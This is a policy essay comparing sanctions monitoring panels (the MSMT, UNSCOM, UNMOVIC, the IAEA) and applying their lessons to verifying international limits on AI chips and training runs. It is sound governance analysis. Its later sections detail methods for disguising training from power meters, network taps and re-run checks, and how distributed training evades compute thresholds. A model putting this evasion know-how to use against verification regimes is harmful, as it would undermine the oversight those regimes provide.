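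38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) points out that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), by working outside the UN, also lost the weight that Chinese and Russian agreement had given the panel's findings. The article also warned that MSMT members might treat China leniently to protect their trade, or Russia to help ceasefire talks over Ukraine. The team has not avoided either country. It devoted its first report to Russia and said in its second that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks, though outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

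### Who accepts the findings

North Korea has called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) a "ghost group" since early 2025 and did so again in September 2026, according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026). North Korea says that a body formed outside the UN has no right to investigate its dealings with other countries. But it also rejects the UN sanctions, so a new UN panel would hardly satisfy it.

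38 North expected China and Russia to call the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) illegitimate and politically driven. Russia had made similar accusations against the UN panel while a Russian expert was serving on it. The claim that the MSMT is illegal seems weak, because governments are free to publish evidence that others are breaking binding resolutions. The complaint about bias is more serious, since every member is on the same side of the dispute.

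According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), even some Security Council members appear to think that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team lacks the authority of a body the Council created. The report suggests that the team admit more members and explain how it works. Both would help, although a neutral government might not want to join a group that so openly opposes two permanent members of the Council.

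Neutral governments may also ignore the findings. 38 North expected most of them to do so, because enforcement costs money and cooperation could look like siding with the West. It expected multinational companies to pay more attention, for fear of losing access to Western banks. Penton-Voak had seen banks and insurers use the panel's reports, and they can use a ship's number whether or not it comes from the UN.

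In late October 2026 the team's eleven members and the European Union issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activity and overseas workers, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported. EU sanctions also bind 23 countries outside the team, so the team's findings can matter beyond its members. But because the EU had its own sanctions on North Korea long before the team existed, this is weak evidence of whether a neutral country would act.

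China does not seem to have stopped accepting North Korean workers. According to the MSMT, 10,000 to 20,000 of them left China between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

### A team of chip-producing states

The states that make advanced AI chips could form a team like the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) without a Security Council vote. The United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already belong to the MSMT. Their companies design most of the chips, make most of the specialised memory and build much of the factory equipment. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, would be the main addition. It has no seat at the UN, so a team outside the UN could include it more easily, though China would object.

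Such a team would have much better access to records than the MSMT, which relies largely on intelligence to learn about North Korea's trade. The members could require their own companies to report how many chips they made and who bought them. They could also use their control of supply to get answers from distributors in neutral countries. The team would know far less about chips that China designed and made itself.

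A chip monitoring team would also need an agreed rule to enforce. The MSMT reports on breaches of UN resolutions that bind every UN member and that China and Russia voted for. Without an AI agreement, a chip team could report only breaches of its members' own export laws, which other countries never accepted. China would probably describe the team as an American export control office, with some justification.

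The team would find it even harder to be credible when reporting on its own members' companies, which would sell most of the chips under investigation. American companies also own most of the world's large AI data centres. A finding that stopped deliveries to a foreign AI laboratory could help its American competitors. If the team followed the MSMT's example and assigned no blame to companies, it might expose smugglers without asking why a chip designer had kept supplying them.

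Penton-Voak's recusal rule would help a little. Japanese investigators could examine an American chip designer, for example, and Americans could examine a South Korean memory maker. But these companies buy from and sell to one another, so an investigator's government might still have an interest in the result.

The team could reduce this problem by letting reviewers from countries that buy chips but don't make advanced ones, such as Brazil, read every case file. The reviewers could challenge the team's findings, as Chinese and Russian experts once did, and publish a dissent, but they couldn't block a report. Members would worry about leaks of trade secrets and intelligence, so they might insist that the reviewers read the most sensitive files on site.

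The reviewers should also see the leads that the team dropped. Suppose the team received 100 credible leads, 60 about outside companies and 40 about members' companies, and published findings on 30 outside companies and two members' companies. It would have confirmed half of the leads about outside companies but only 5 per cent of those about members' companies. Members' companies might obey the rules more often, but the reviewers would know to start with the 38 dropped leads about them.

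## Expert panels compared with standing inspectorates

The UN's North Korea panel could not enter the country, and neither could the eleven governments that took over its work. A standing inspectorate is a permanent technical body with staff, laboratories and a legal right to visit sites, and it does much of its work inside the countries it monitors. The two best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which does similar work on chemicals.

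The Security Council also created two inspectorates for Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998, while the IAEA handled nuclear inspections. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 and worked in Iraq from November 2002 until the war of March 2003.

### What each body has to work with

The IAEA and OPCW figures are round numbers for the mid-2020s.

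| Body | Right of entry | Staff | Yearly budget | Laboratories | Length of mandate | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | None without the host's consent | Usually 5 to 8 experts | About $3 million for North Korea | None | Usually a year | Any permanent member, by vetoing renewal |
| UNSCOM | Any site in Iraq | Small core, plus inspectors on loan from governments | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets; a share of oil revenue from 1996 | Outside teams | Open-ended | The Security Council |
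| UNMOVIC | Any site in Iraq | About 100 inspectors in Iraq in early 2003 | About $80 million | One in Baghdad, plus outside laboratories | Open-ended | The Security Council |
| IAEA | Declared nuclear sites; wider access if the state has agreed to it | About 2,500, including nearly 300 inspectors | About €160 million for inspection work | Its own near Vienna, plus a network | Indefinite | A state can leave the nuclear treaty on three months' notice |
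| OPCW | Declared chemical sites; any other site if a member demands it | About 500 | About €85 million | Its own near The Hague, plus a network | Indefinite | A state can leave on 90 days' notice |

UNMOVIC's budget is an estimate. The Iraq inspectors received 0.8 per cent of the oil revenue that the UN controlled, which GAO put at $51 billion from 1997 to 2001:

0.008 × $51 billion ÷ 5 ≈ $82 million a year.

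A panel is far cheaper than a standing inspectorate, but an inspectorate with an open-ended mandate is much harder to end, because the Security Council must pass a resolution to end it and any permanent member can veto that resolution. UNMOVIC lasted until June 2007, four years after the fall of the Iraqi government it was inspecting.

A permanent body can take over work when a temporary one closes, as the OPCW did in Syria. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons there. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. Russia had no veto in the OPCW, and the following June the members voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the organisation's own staff.

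### What inspectors found in Iraq

Until 1995 Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's inspectors found packaging in Iraq from growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and used it to identify a foreign supplier. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), the supplier told the inspectors which types of medium it had sold and how much.

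Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media in the late 1980s and said that it was for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, which made this nearly two centuries' supply. Inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, it admitted that it had put them into weapons. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main production plant, in 1996, according to its *Chronology of Main Events*.

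A panel of experts could have written to the supplier if it had known whom to ask, but it could not have found the packaging or counted what was left in Iraqi stores. Without that count, Iraq could have kept saying that the material was in hospitals.

The inspectors used several other methods, none reliable alone. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that cameras deterred some cheating, but that Iraq often avoided using the equipment they filmed. Interviews suffered from vague questions and a shortage of interpreters who understood the science. Samples gave stronger evidence, though sometimes years late. Inspectors found traces of the nerve agent VX on factory equipment only in 1997, and some early samples tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain only after laboratory methods improved. UNMOVIC recommended keeping samples for 15 years.

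The right to enter also has to cover undeclared places. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret weapons programme, parts of which were in other buildings at one of those sites. UNSCOM and later UNMOVIC could arrive anywhere without notice.

UNMOVIC's months in Iraq before the war are the clearest test of what access adds, because outsiders had just assessed Iraq's weapons programmes without it. In May 2002, GAO cited indications from several sources that Iraq was still developing banned weapons. The CIA thought Iraq had probably restarted its programmes, but admitted that this was hard to judge without inspectors.

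UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, including 88 sites not previously inspected. It found no stocks of biological or chemical weapons. Inspectors used ground-penetrating radar to check governments' tips about underground facilities and found nothing significant. The IAEA examined aluminium tubes that the United States said were for uranium centrifuges and concluded that they were probably for rockets. UNMOVIC did find that the Al Samoud 2 missile violated the 150 km range limit, and Iraq had begun destroying these missiles when the war started.

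An American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles either. UNMOVIC had not said that there were none, because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991 and could not prove what had happened to them. UNMOVIC later called proving such a negative "in many cases" a "mission impossible". Inspectors could still have told governments that the intelligence was failing wherever they checked it, which an outside panel could not have done.

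### Two notices for every shipment

In March 1996 the Security Council adopted resolution 1051, which set up a system for monitoring Iraq's trade in dual-use goods. Its designers expected the embargo to end eventually and wanted a way to watch what Iraq bought afterwards. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995) sets out the design, which worked roughly like this:

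1. Iraq notified the inspectors' centre in Baghdad of a planned import. A joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York gave the purchase a unique number, which Iraq passed to the supplier.
2. Before shipment, the supplier's government sent the joint unit its own notice, naming the supplier, the item, the end user and the expected date.
3. The joint unit compared the two notices.
4. Inspectors checked the goods at the border or a customs depot and could tag them. They checked them again after installation and on later visits.
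5. If inspectors found an item that Iraq should have notified but had not, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and it could lose the item.

Iraq had to report more kinds of goods than its suppliers did, which kept the burden on other governments fairly light. A transit country had to tell the joint unit if it learned that goods passing through were really going to Iraq. If Iraq bought more of something than its civilian industry could need, the joint unit would tell it to stop and then advise all states not to sign new contracts. Only UNSCOM and the IAEA could see the notices, because suppliers feared that their commercial secrets would leak.

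The system did not license anything, so no government could use it to put a hold on a sale. But the 661 Committee still had to approve the same goods while the embargo lasted. The system's lists later became part of the Goods Review List, which narrowed the committee's work.

All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, some with reservations. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996), Egypt worried that the system had no end date, and Russia insisted that it "does not constitute a precedent".

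### How well it worked and why it stopped

Iraq had to start sending notices by late May 1996, and the inspectors left in December 1998, so the full system ran for about two and a half years. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import from this period in a banned programme. In 2006 UNMOVIC said the system had given "a high degree of confidence" that nobody had diverted the goods, but it was praising a method it had inherited and used. The embargo also kept imports low, so this record does not show how the system would have coped with normal trade.

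The inspectors also found dual-use goods for which nobody had submitted a notice. Iraq said that its factories had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who imported them through their own networks. Comparing notices could not have revealed these purchases, which inspectors discovered by being in the buildings.

UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. Suppliers' governments kept sending notices to New York, while Iraq kept preparing its own notices but did not send them until shortly before inspections resumed. In the meantime, Iraq imported at least 380 engines for the Al Samoud 2 missile through trading companies. Most of the biological and chemical equipment it bought outside the system in those years turned out to be for permitted uses,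 but nobody in New York could have known that from the suppliers' notices. The IAEA (2003) said its own work from outside Iraq in this period was "no substitute for on-site inspections".

The system briefly had both notices and inspectors again in the winter of 2002–03, until the war ended it. It was meant to operate with the embargo lifted and Iraq trading freely, but it never ran under those conditions.

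### Consent, delay and spying

UNSCOM's formal powers were about as strong as an inspectorate's can be, but Iraq still blocked its teams from some sites, manhandled an inspector and temporarily expelled its American inspectors. Iraq cooperated much more in 2002, in good part because American and British forces were gathering nearby. UNMOVIC thought the power to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print" for later inspections. Nobody could use the threat of invasion to get inspectors into a data centre in the United States or China.

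UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months because governments lent it staff, aircraft and equipment free of charge. This reliance on governments did lasting damage to its reputation. Iraq had long accused it of working for American intelligence, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US agencies had used its operations to listen to Iraqi military communications. UNMOVIC's later account describes only a "strong perception" of American influence, which seems too mild.

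UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN staff, trained them for several weeks and bought most of its own equipment. It had nearly three years to prepare, mostly because Iraq would not let it in. It accepted intelligence from governments but gave none back. This protected its independence, but UNMOVIC acknowledged that some governments may have withheld information because they got nothing in return.

### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

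A permanent inspectorate can lose its access too. After the June 2025 bombing of its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping prepare the way for the attacks. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, but Iran kept them out of the bombed enrichment plants. They could no longer verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they had measured regularly until the attacks.

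A gap in monitoring is hard to repair. While seals and cameras are working, inspectors only have to check what has changed since their last visit. After a long break, they have to count everything again, and they can't be sure that what they find is all there was.

In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Arab News reported on 10 September. The agency's board decides by majority vote, so Russia and China, which blocked the Iran panel's extension in the Council, could not block the referral. In November the G7 governments were still asking Iran to resume cooperation with the inspectors.

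### What could start within months

A panel on AI chips could begin with work that needs no right of entry. Its experts could trace seized chips, look up the owners of suspicious buyers, compare sellers' records and watch construction sites by satellite. They could also interview engineers who had left the suspected company or country.

Inspectors would need to count the chips in a data centre, check seals, copy machine records, question staff at work and get the access required to establish what the chips had computed. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three depend mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could start with relatively little preparation, but may fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well. The other three use security features in chips, taps on the network between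 chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues think these could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

An inspectorate would not have to be huge. Suppose it visited 200 large data centres four times a year, with four inspectors spending five working days on each visit, including travel and the report. That comes to

200 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 16,000 working days.

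If each inspector could spend 100 days a year on visits, the job would take 160 inspectors, a little over half as many as the IAEA has. UNMOVIC's annual budget was roughly $800,000 for each inspector it had in Iraq, and at that rate 160 inspectors would cost $128 million a year. A levy of about 0.04 per cent on $300 billion of chip sales would cover this, a much smaller percentage than the share of Iraq's oil revenue that funded UNMOVIC.

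The parties could start a panel at once and train inspectors while it worked. They should avoid borrowing inspectors from governments to save time, because some might be spies. The risk is greater than it was in Iraq, where a spy could learn what a factory made, because a spy in a data centre might leave with a copy of the model.

### Would matched notices work for AI chips?

The 1051 design suits AI chips in several ways. The designer or server maker would report each chip's serial number and first buyer, the buyer would report receiving it, and inspectors would check it on site. Inspectors would not need to tag chips that contain their own secret keys. Most purchases could go ahead without a committee's approval, which would avoid the long holds that delayed Iraq's pumps and generators.

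Chips are also easier to account for than some nuclear materials. An inspector can count chips exactly, whereas an IAEA inspector at a plant that handles plutonium in liquid form has to allow for measurement error. But mismatches between notices would have to be very rare, and the joint unit would have to resolve nearly all of them. If notices failed to match for 1 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million advanced chips, about 200,000 chips would be unexplained, enough for twenty of the hypothetical clusters of ten thousand.

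Resellers would be the equivalent of Iraq's "local market". If a distributor and a secret buyer both failed to report a resale, the system would have a record of only the first sale. The agreement should therefore hold the last registered owner responsible until someone else accepted the chips. It could also adopt the presumption from Resolution 1051, letting inspectors seal any unregistered chips they found until the owner explained where they came from. Destroying them, as the rules for Iraq allowed, would be too harsh a penalty for what might be a clerical mistake.

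Resolution 1051 covered goods that crossed a border into one defeated country, with separate notices from Iraq and the foreign supplier. Many AI chips go from an American designer to an American data centre, so the same government would supervise both the seller and the buyer. China would be in the same position with chips that its own companies design and make. The seller's and buyer's notices would then be much less independent than under Resolution 1051, and a government that wanted to hide a cluster could tell both companies what to write. To check the notices, inspectors would need to see how many chips left the factory and how many arrived at the data centre.

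## Monitoring chips compared with monitoring training

Even a perfect record of every AI chip's location would not show what the chips compute. This gap matters little for an agreement that limits who may own chips, but it is a serious problem for one that limits the size of training runs.

UN sanctions bodies have mostly monitored goods, ships and money crossing borders. A border crossing leaves evidence with a seller, a carrier, a customs office and a bank, often in several countries, so investigators who get nothing from one can try another. The shipment is also often a violation in itself. Sending rockets to an embargoed army, for example, breaks the rules whatever the army does with them. The Security Council has also banned activities such as Iran's uranium enrichment, but it left IAEA inspectors to check those.

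A company that broke a limit on training would do so inside its own building, with equipment it had bought legally, and it might hold all the records itself. It could also switch the chips back to permitted work before inspectors arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that computing power is much more dual-use than nuclear material.

### Ninety days with ten thousand chips

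Suppose a company runs the imaginary cluster of ten thousand H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, as before, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or three times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. The company could instead spend the 90 days answering customers' questions with a model it already had. The invoices, serial numbers and customs forms would be identical.

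When a model answers a question, which engineers call inference, the chips only calculate predictions. In training, they must also calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. Training therefore takes about three times as many operations per token, and the chips have to keep sharing their adjustments with one another. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposed rules implicitly depend on monitors being able to tell training from inference.

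### Accounting for the chip-hours

According to Baker and colleagues, monitors have to check that the work a company declares is what the company says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

Monitors could add up chip-hours at known data centres. The company in the example has 21.6 million chip-hours over the 90 days, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million. If monitors can confirm that more than about 68 per cent of the hours went on permitted work, too few remain for such a run. A stricter limit on training would require much more accurate monitoring, because with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP they would have to confirm about 97 per cent.

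The table compares the main methods, drawing largely on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it measures | What it can prove | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and chip counts | Number, type and location of chips | The most computation a site could do | Usable now, given access | Size and location of data centres, including military ones |
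| Power measurements | Electricity use over time | That the computing has the pattern of training | Simulations and tests on single chips | When and how hard a site is working |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Research stage | Models and customer data, unless the device keeps only fingerprints |
| Limits on connection speed | Capacity of the links between groups of chips | That ordinary large-scale training is impractical | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Little beyond the network layout |
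| Re-running logged work | Whether the same code and data give the same result | That the declared work took place | Needs computers that both sides trust | Code, data and the model |
| Features built into chips | Signed records of what the chip ran | Potentially, exactly what ran | Years away against a determined state | Potentially everything, if the protection fails |
| Inspectors | Chips, cables, seals and records | That counts and equipment are as declared | Usable now, given access | Anything they see or copy |
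| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Hidden sites and false records, if others confirm them | Closest to ready | Whatever the person discloses |

### Listening to the power supply

During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter on the facility's electricity supply, reading at least twice a second, would detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations.

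They also tested eight ways of disguising training. Over a full day, the meter detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. With 200 monitored data centres, a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 73 false alarms a year, which a small inspectorate could follow up.

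All of this comes from simulated power data, however. The meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

Sensors closer to the chip can pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electric current of a chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. After they strengthened it against attempts to disguise training, it detected training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the four methods they tried.

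Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and flagged any later activity that looked different, so the system did not need to predict how training might be disguised. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It can fail if the first recording is incomplete or the operator tampers with it, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

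These results are encouraging, but the tests were very small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre behaved the same way, there would be more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Monitors would have to combine the signals before sending anyone to investigate.

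### Checking the traffic and re-running the work

A network tap records data as it moves between chips or in and out of the building. Storing all of it would be impractical and would reveal the company's secrets to the monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes keeping only a timestamped hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes. If asked later, the company would have to show that its declared work matches the stored codes. The method provides evidence of what ran, but someone still has to decide whether it was allowed.

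Monitors could also make large-scale training impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. The slow links could carry text answers but not the constant exchange of adjustments between groups that such training requires. This is one of the less intrusive options because monitors would need to inspect the cables but not see any code.

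Re-running is more intrusive. A developer would keep the code, the training data and snapshots of the model at regular intervals. Monitors would pick two snapshots, repeat the computation from the first and check whether the result matched the second. They would have to allow for small differences, because chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice. Repeating 1 per cent of the 90-day run would take a separate cluster of 1,000 chips about nine days.

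Both sides would have to trust that cluster not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Researchers also need better ways to detect false logs that would pass a partial check. Even an accurate log covers only the work recorded in it, so monitors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

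### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could in principle sign a record of the programs it ran, much as it could sign a message about its location. According to Baker and colleagues, this could have the smallest margin of error of any method, but it relies on hardware held by the party under suspicion. Older chips without the necessary security features might need replacing.

Experts disagree widely about when this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data without showing each other the data. The board thinks this feature could support some checks now but would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount.

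Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about adding a secure processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. That time has passed, and no such device appears to be in general use.

### People inside the building

Inspectors can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it. Besides counting chips, they would be most useful for checking that the meters and taps are in the right place and that nobody has bypassed them.

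Staff may know what the measurements miss, and the more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. The paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. If that many people knew about a prohibited training run, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 98 per cent. For a team of ten, it is about 18 per cent. A government running a secret project would also choose loyal people and watch them, so each would be less likely to report it than staff at an ordinary company.

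### A draft treaty that limits both

The most detailed published attempt to combine chip control with training limits is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI much more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. They want to stop the development of such AI, possibly for decades, so their limits are far stricter than the EU's.

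The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the hypothetical cluster of ten thousand chips would exceed in about three days. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could see the code and data. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to models that existed before the treaty.

To make these limits enforceable, the draft would first require each country, within 120 days, to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility, or declare the facility where it already was. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until monitors had certified their destruction, so governments could not account for missing chips by reporting them as scrap.

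New chips would be monitored from the factory to the declared site, and then at the site by a mix of the methods in the table. If monitors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Because of this rule, immature monitoring technology would be much less of a problem for the monitors but a much bigger one for the owner.

The draft's limit of 16 chips is based on how fast they can compute. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger groups of chips are hard to find if someone hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most sites at a size more than 600 times the draft's limit, but a hidden site with 1,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

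Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, police and informants. These methods could work against a company whose government wants to find it, but not against a project that the government itself is hiding.

For such cases, the draft allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the unanimous approval of an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, much as a sanctions committee member can protect its own companies. The two countries' intelligence agencies could keep looking for violations, but they could not force the other country to let inspectors in.

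### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as concern grows. This is sensible, but the early measures would have to be useful on their own in case the later ones never came.

The draft would also give governments new powers to track chips, monitor training and question researchers. The draft's justification is that a company or government that controlled superintelligent AI could become far more oppressive. That will persuade only people who think such AI is reasonably likely and fairly close. A government that doubts this could still find the surveillance powers useful.

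The ban on research is probably the most controversial part. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training methods and better chips, because progress in either would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for interviews and employment checks. But a small group working on new algorithms may need only ordinary computers, which would leave monitors very little to measure.

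Others might object that the draft is too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips. A country that withdrew could start a prohibited training run almost immediately, whereas destroying the chips would give everyone else much more warning. The draft's position is that the benefits of running existing AI models are worth the shorter notice, provided that governments are willing to act quickly.

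### How the same limit becomes weaker

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay reasonably safe. Four developments threaten these conditions.

The first is more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about

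10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP.

The 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring would finish the training run in about a month, under the draft's assumptions about speed. The estimate is an average over an uneven history, and the trend may not last. But an agreement that never lowered its threshold would gradually stop covering the models that prompted it.

Proposals also disagree on where the threshold should start. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that set a firm limit on training, and the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, was a thousand times the lowest.

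Training can also be spread over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes one developer using several clusters from a community pooling its members' computers. Both have become easier as new methods reduce how often the computers need to communicate. A full set of adjustments for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to send over a link of 25 gigabits a second. If the sites had to exchange it after every ten-second step, their chips would be idle most of the time. Exchanging it every hundred steps would add only about 6 per cent to the training time. These methods also make limits on connection speed less effective.

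*The Closing Window* suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, capping their memory, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would make the monitoring more intrusive. Kryś and colleagues think export controls would still matter, since a distributed training run still needs many chips.

Heavy computing after the initial training is a third problem. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many tasks and adjusting the parameters according to the results. Much of this computation consists of the model producing answers, so its power readings may resemble those of ordinary use. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which involves no training. The draft treaty caps further training but mostly does not limit how much people use existing models.

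Finally, a trained model is a set of files. A model with 100 billion parameters would fit on a cheap portable drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under half an hour. Seizing a shipment of missiles keeps them from the buyer, but shutting down a data centre after someone has copied the model stops only further training there. Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could not stop people from using models already released to the public.

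### Dividing the work

Investigators like those who monitor sanctions could do much of the work of finding chips, such as discovering that ten small clusters held in the names of ten companies belonged to one developer. This work has received fairly little attention. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence: Scher and Thiergart's, and *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues (2024).

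They could sometimes prove a training violation from public documents. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta said it had trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

so nobody would have needed to enter a data centre to establish that the run was over 10²⁵. A developer breaking a treaty would be unlikely to publish those numbers, but a former employee might bring them to an investigator.

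A panel of five or eight people on yearly contracts could not watch power meters around the clock, guard a trusted cluster or re-run a developer's work. Those jobs need a standing inspectorate. Such a panel also could not show that a data centre had done no prohibited training.

The inspectors would still depend on the investigators' count of chips. If a company declared 10,000 chips but had bought 12,000, inspectors who monitored the declared chips perfectly would learn nothing about the other 2,000, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than five months.
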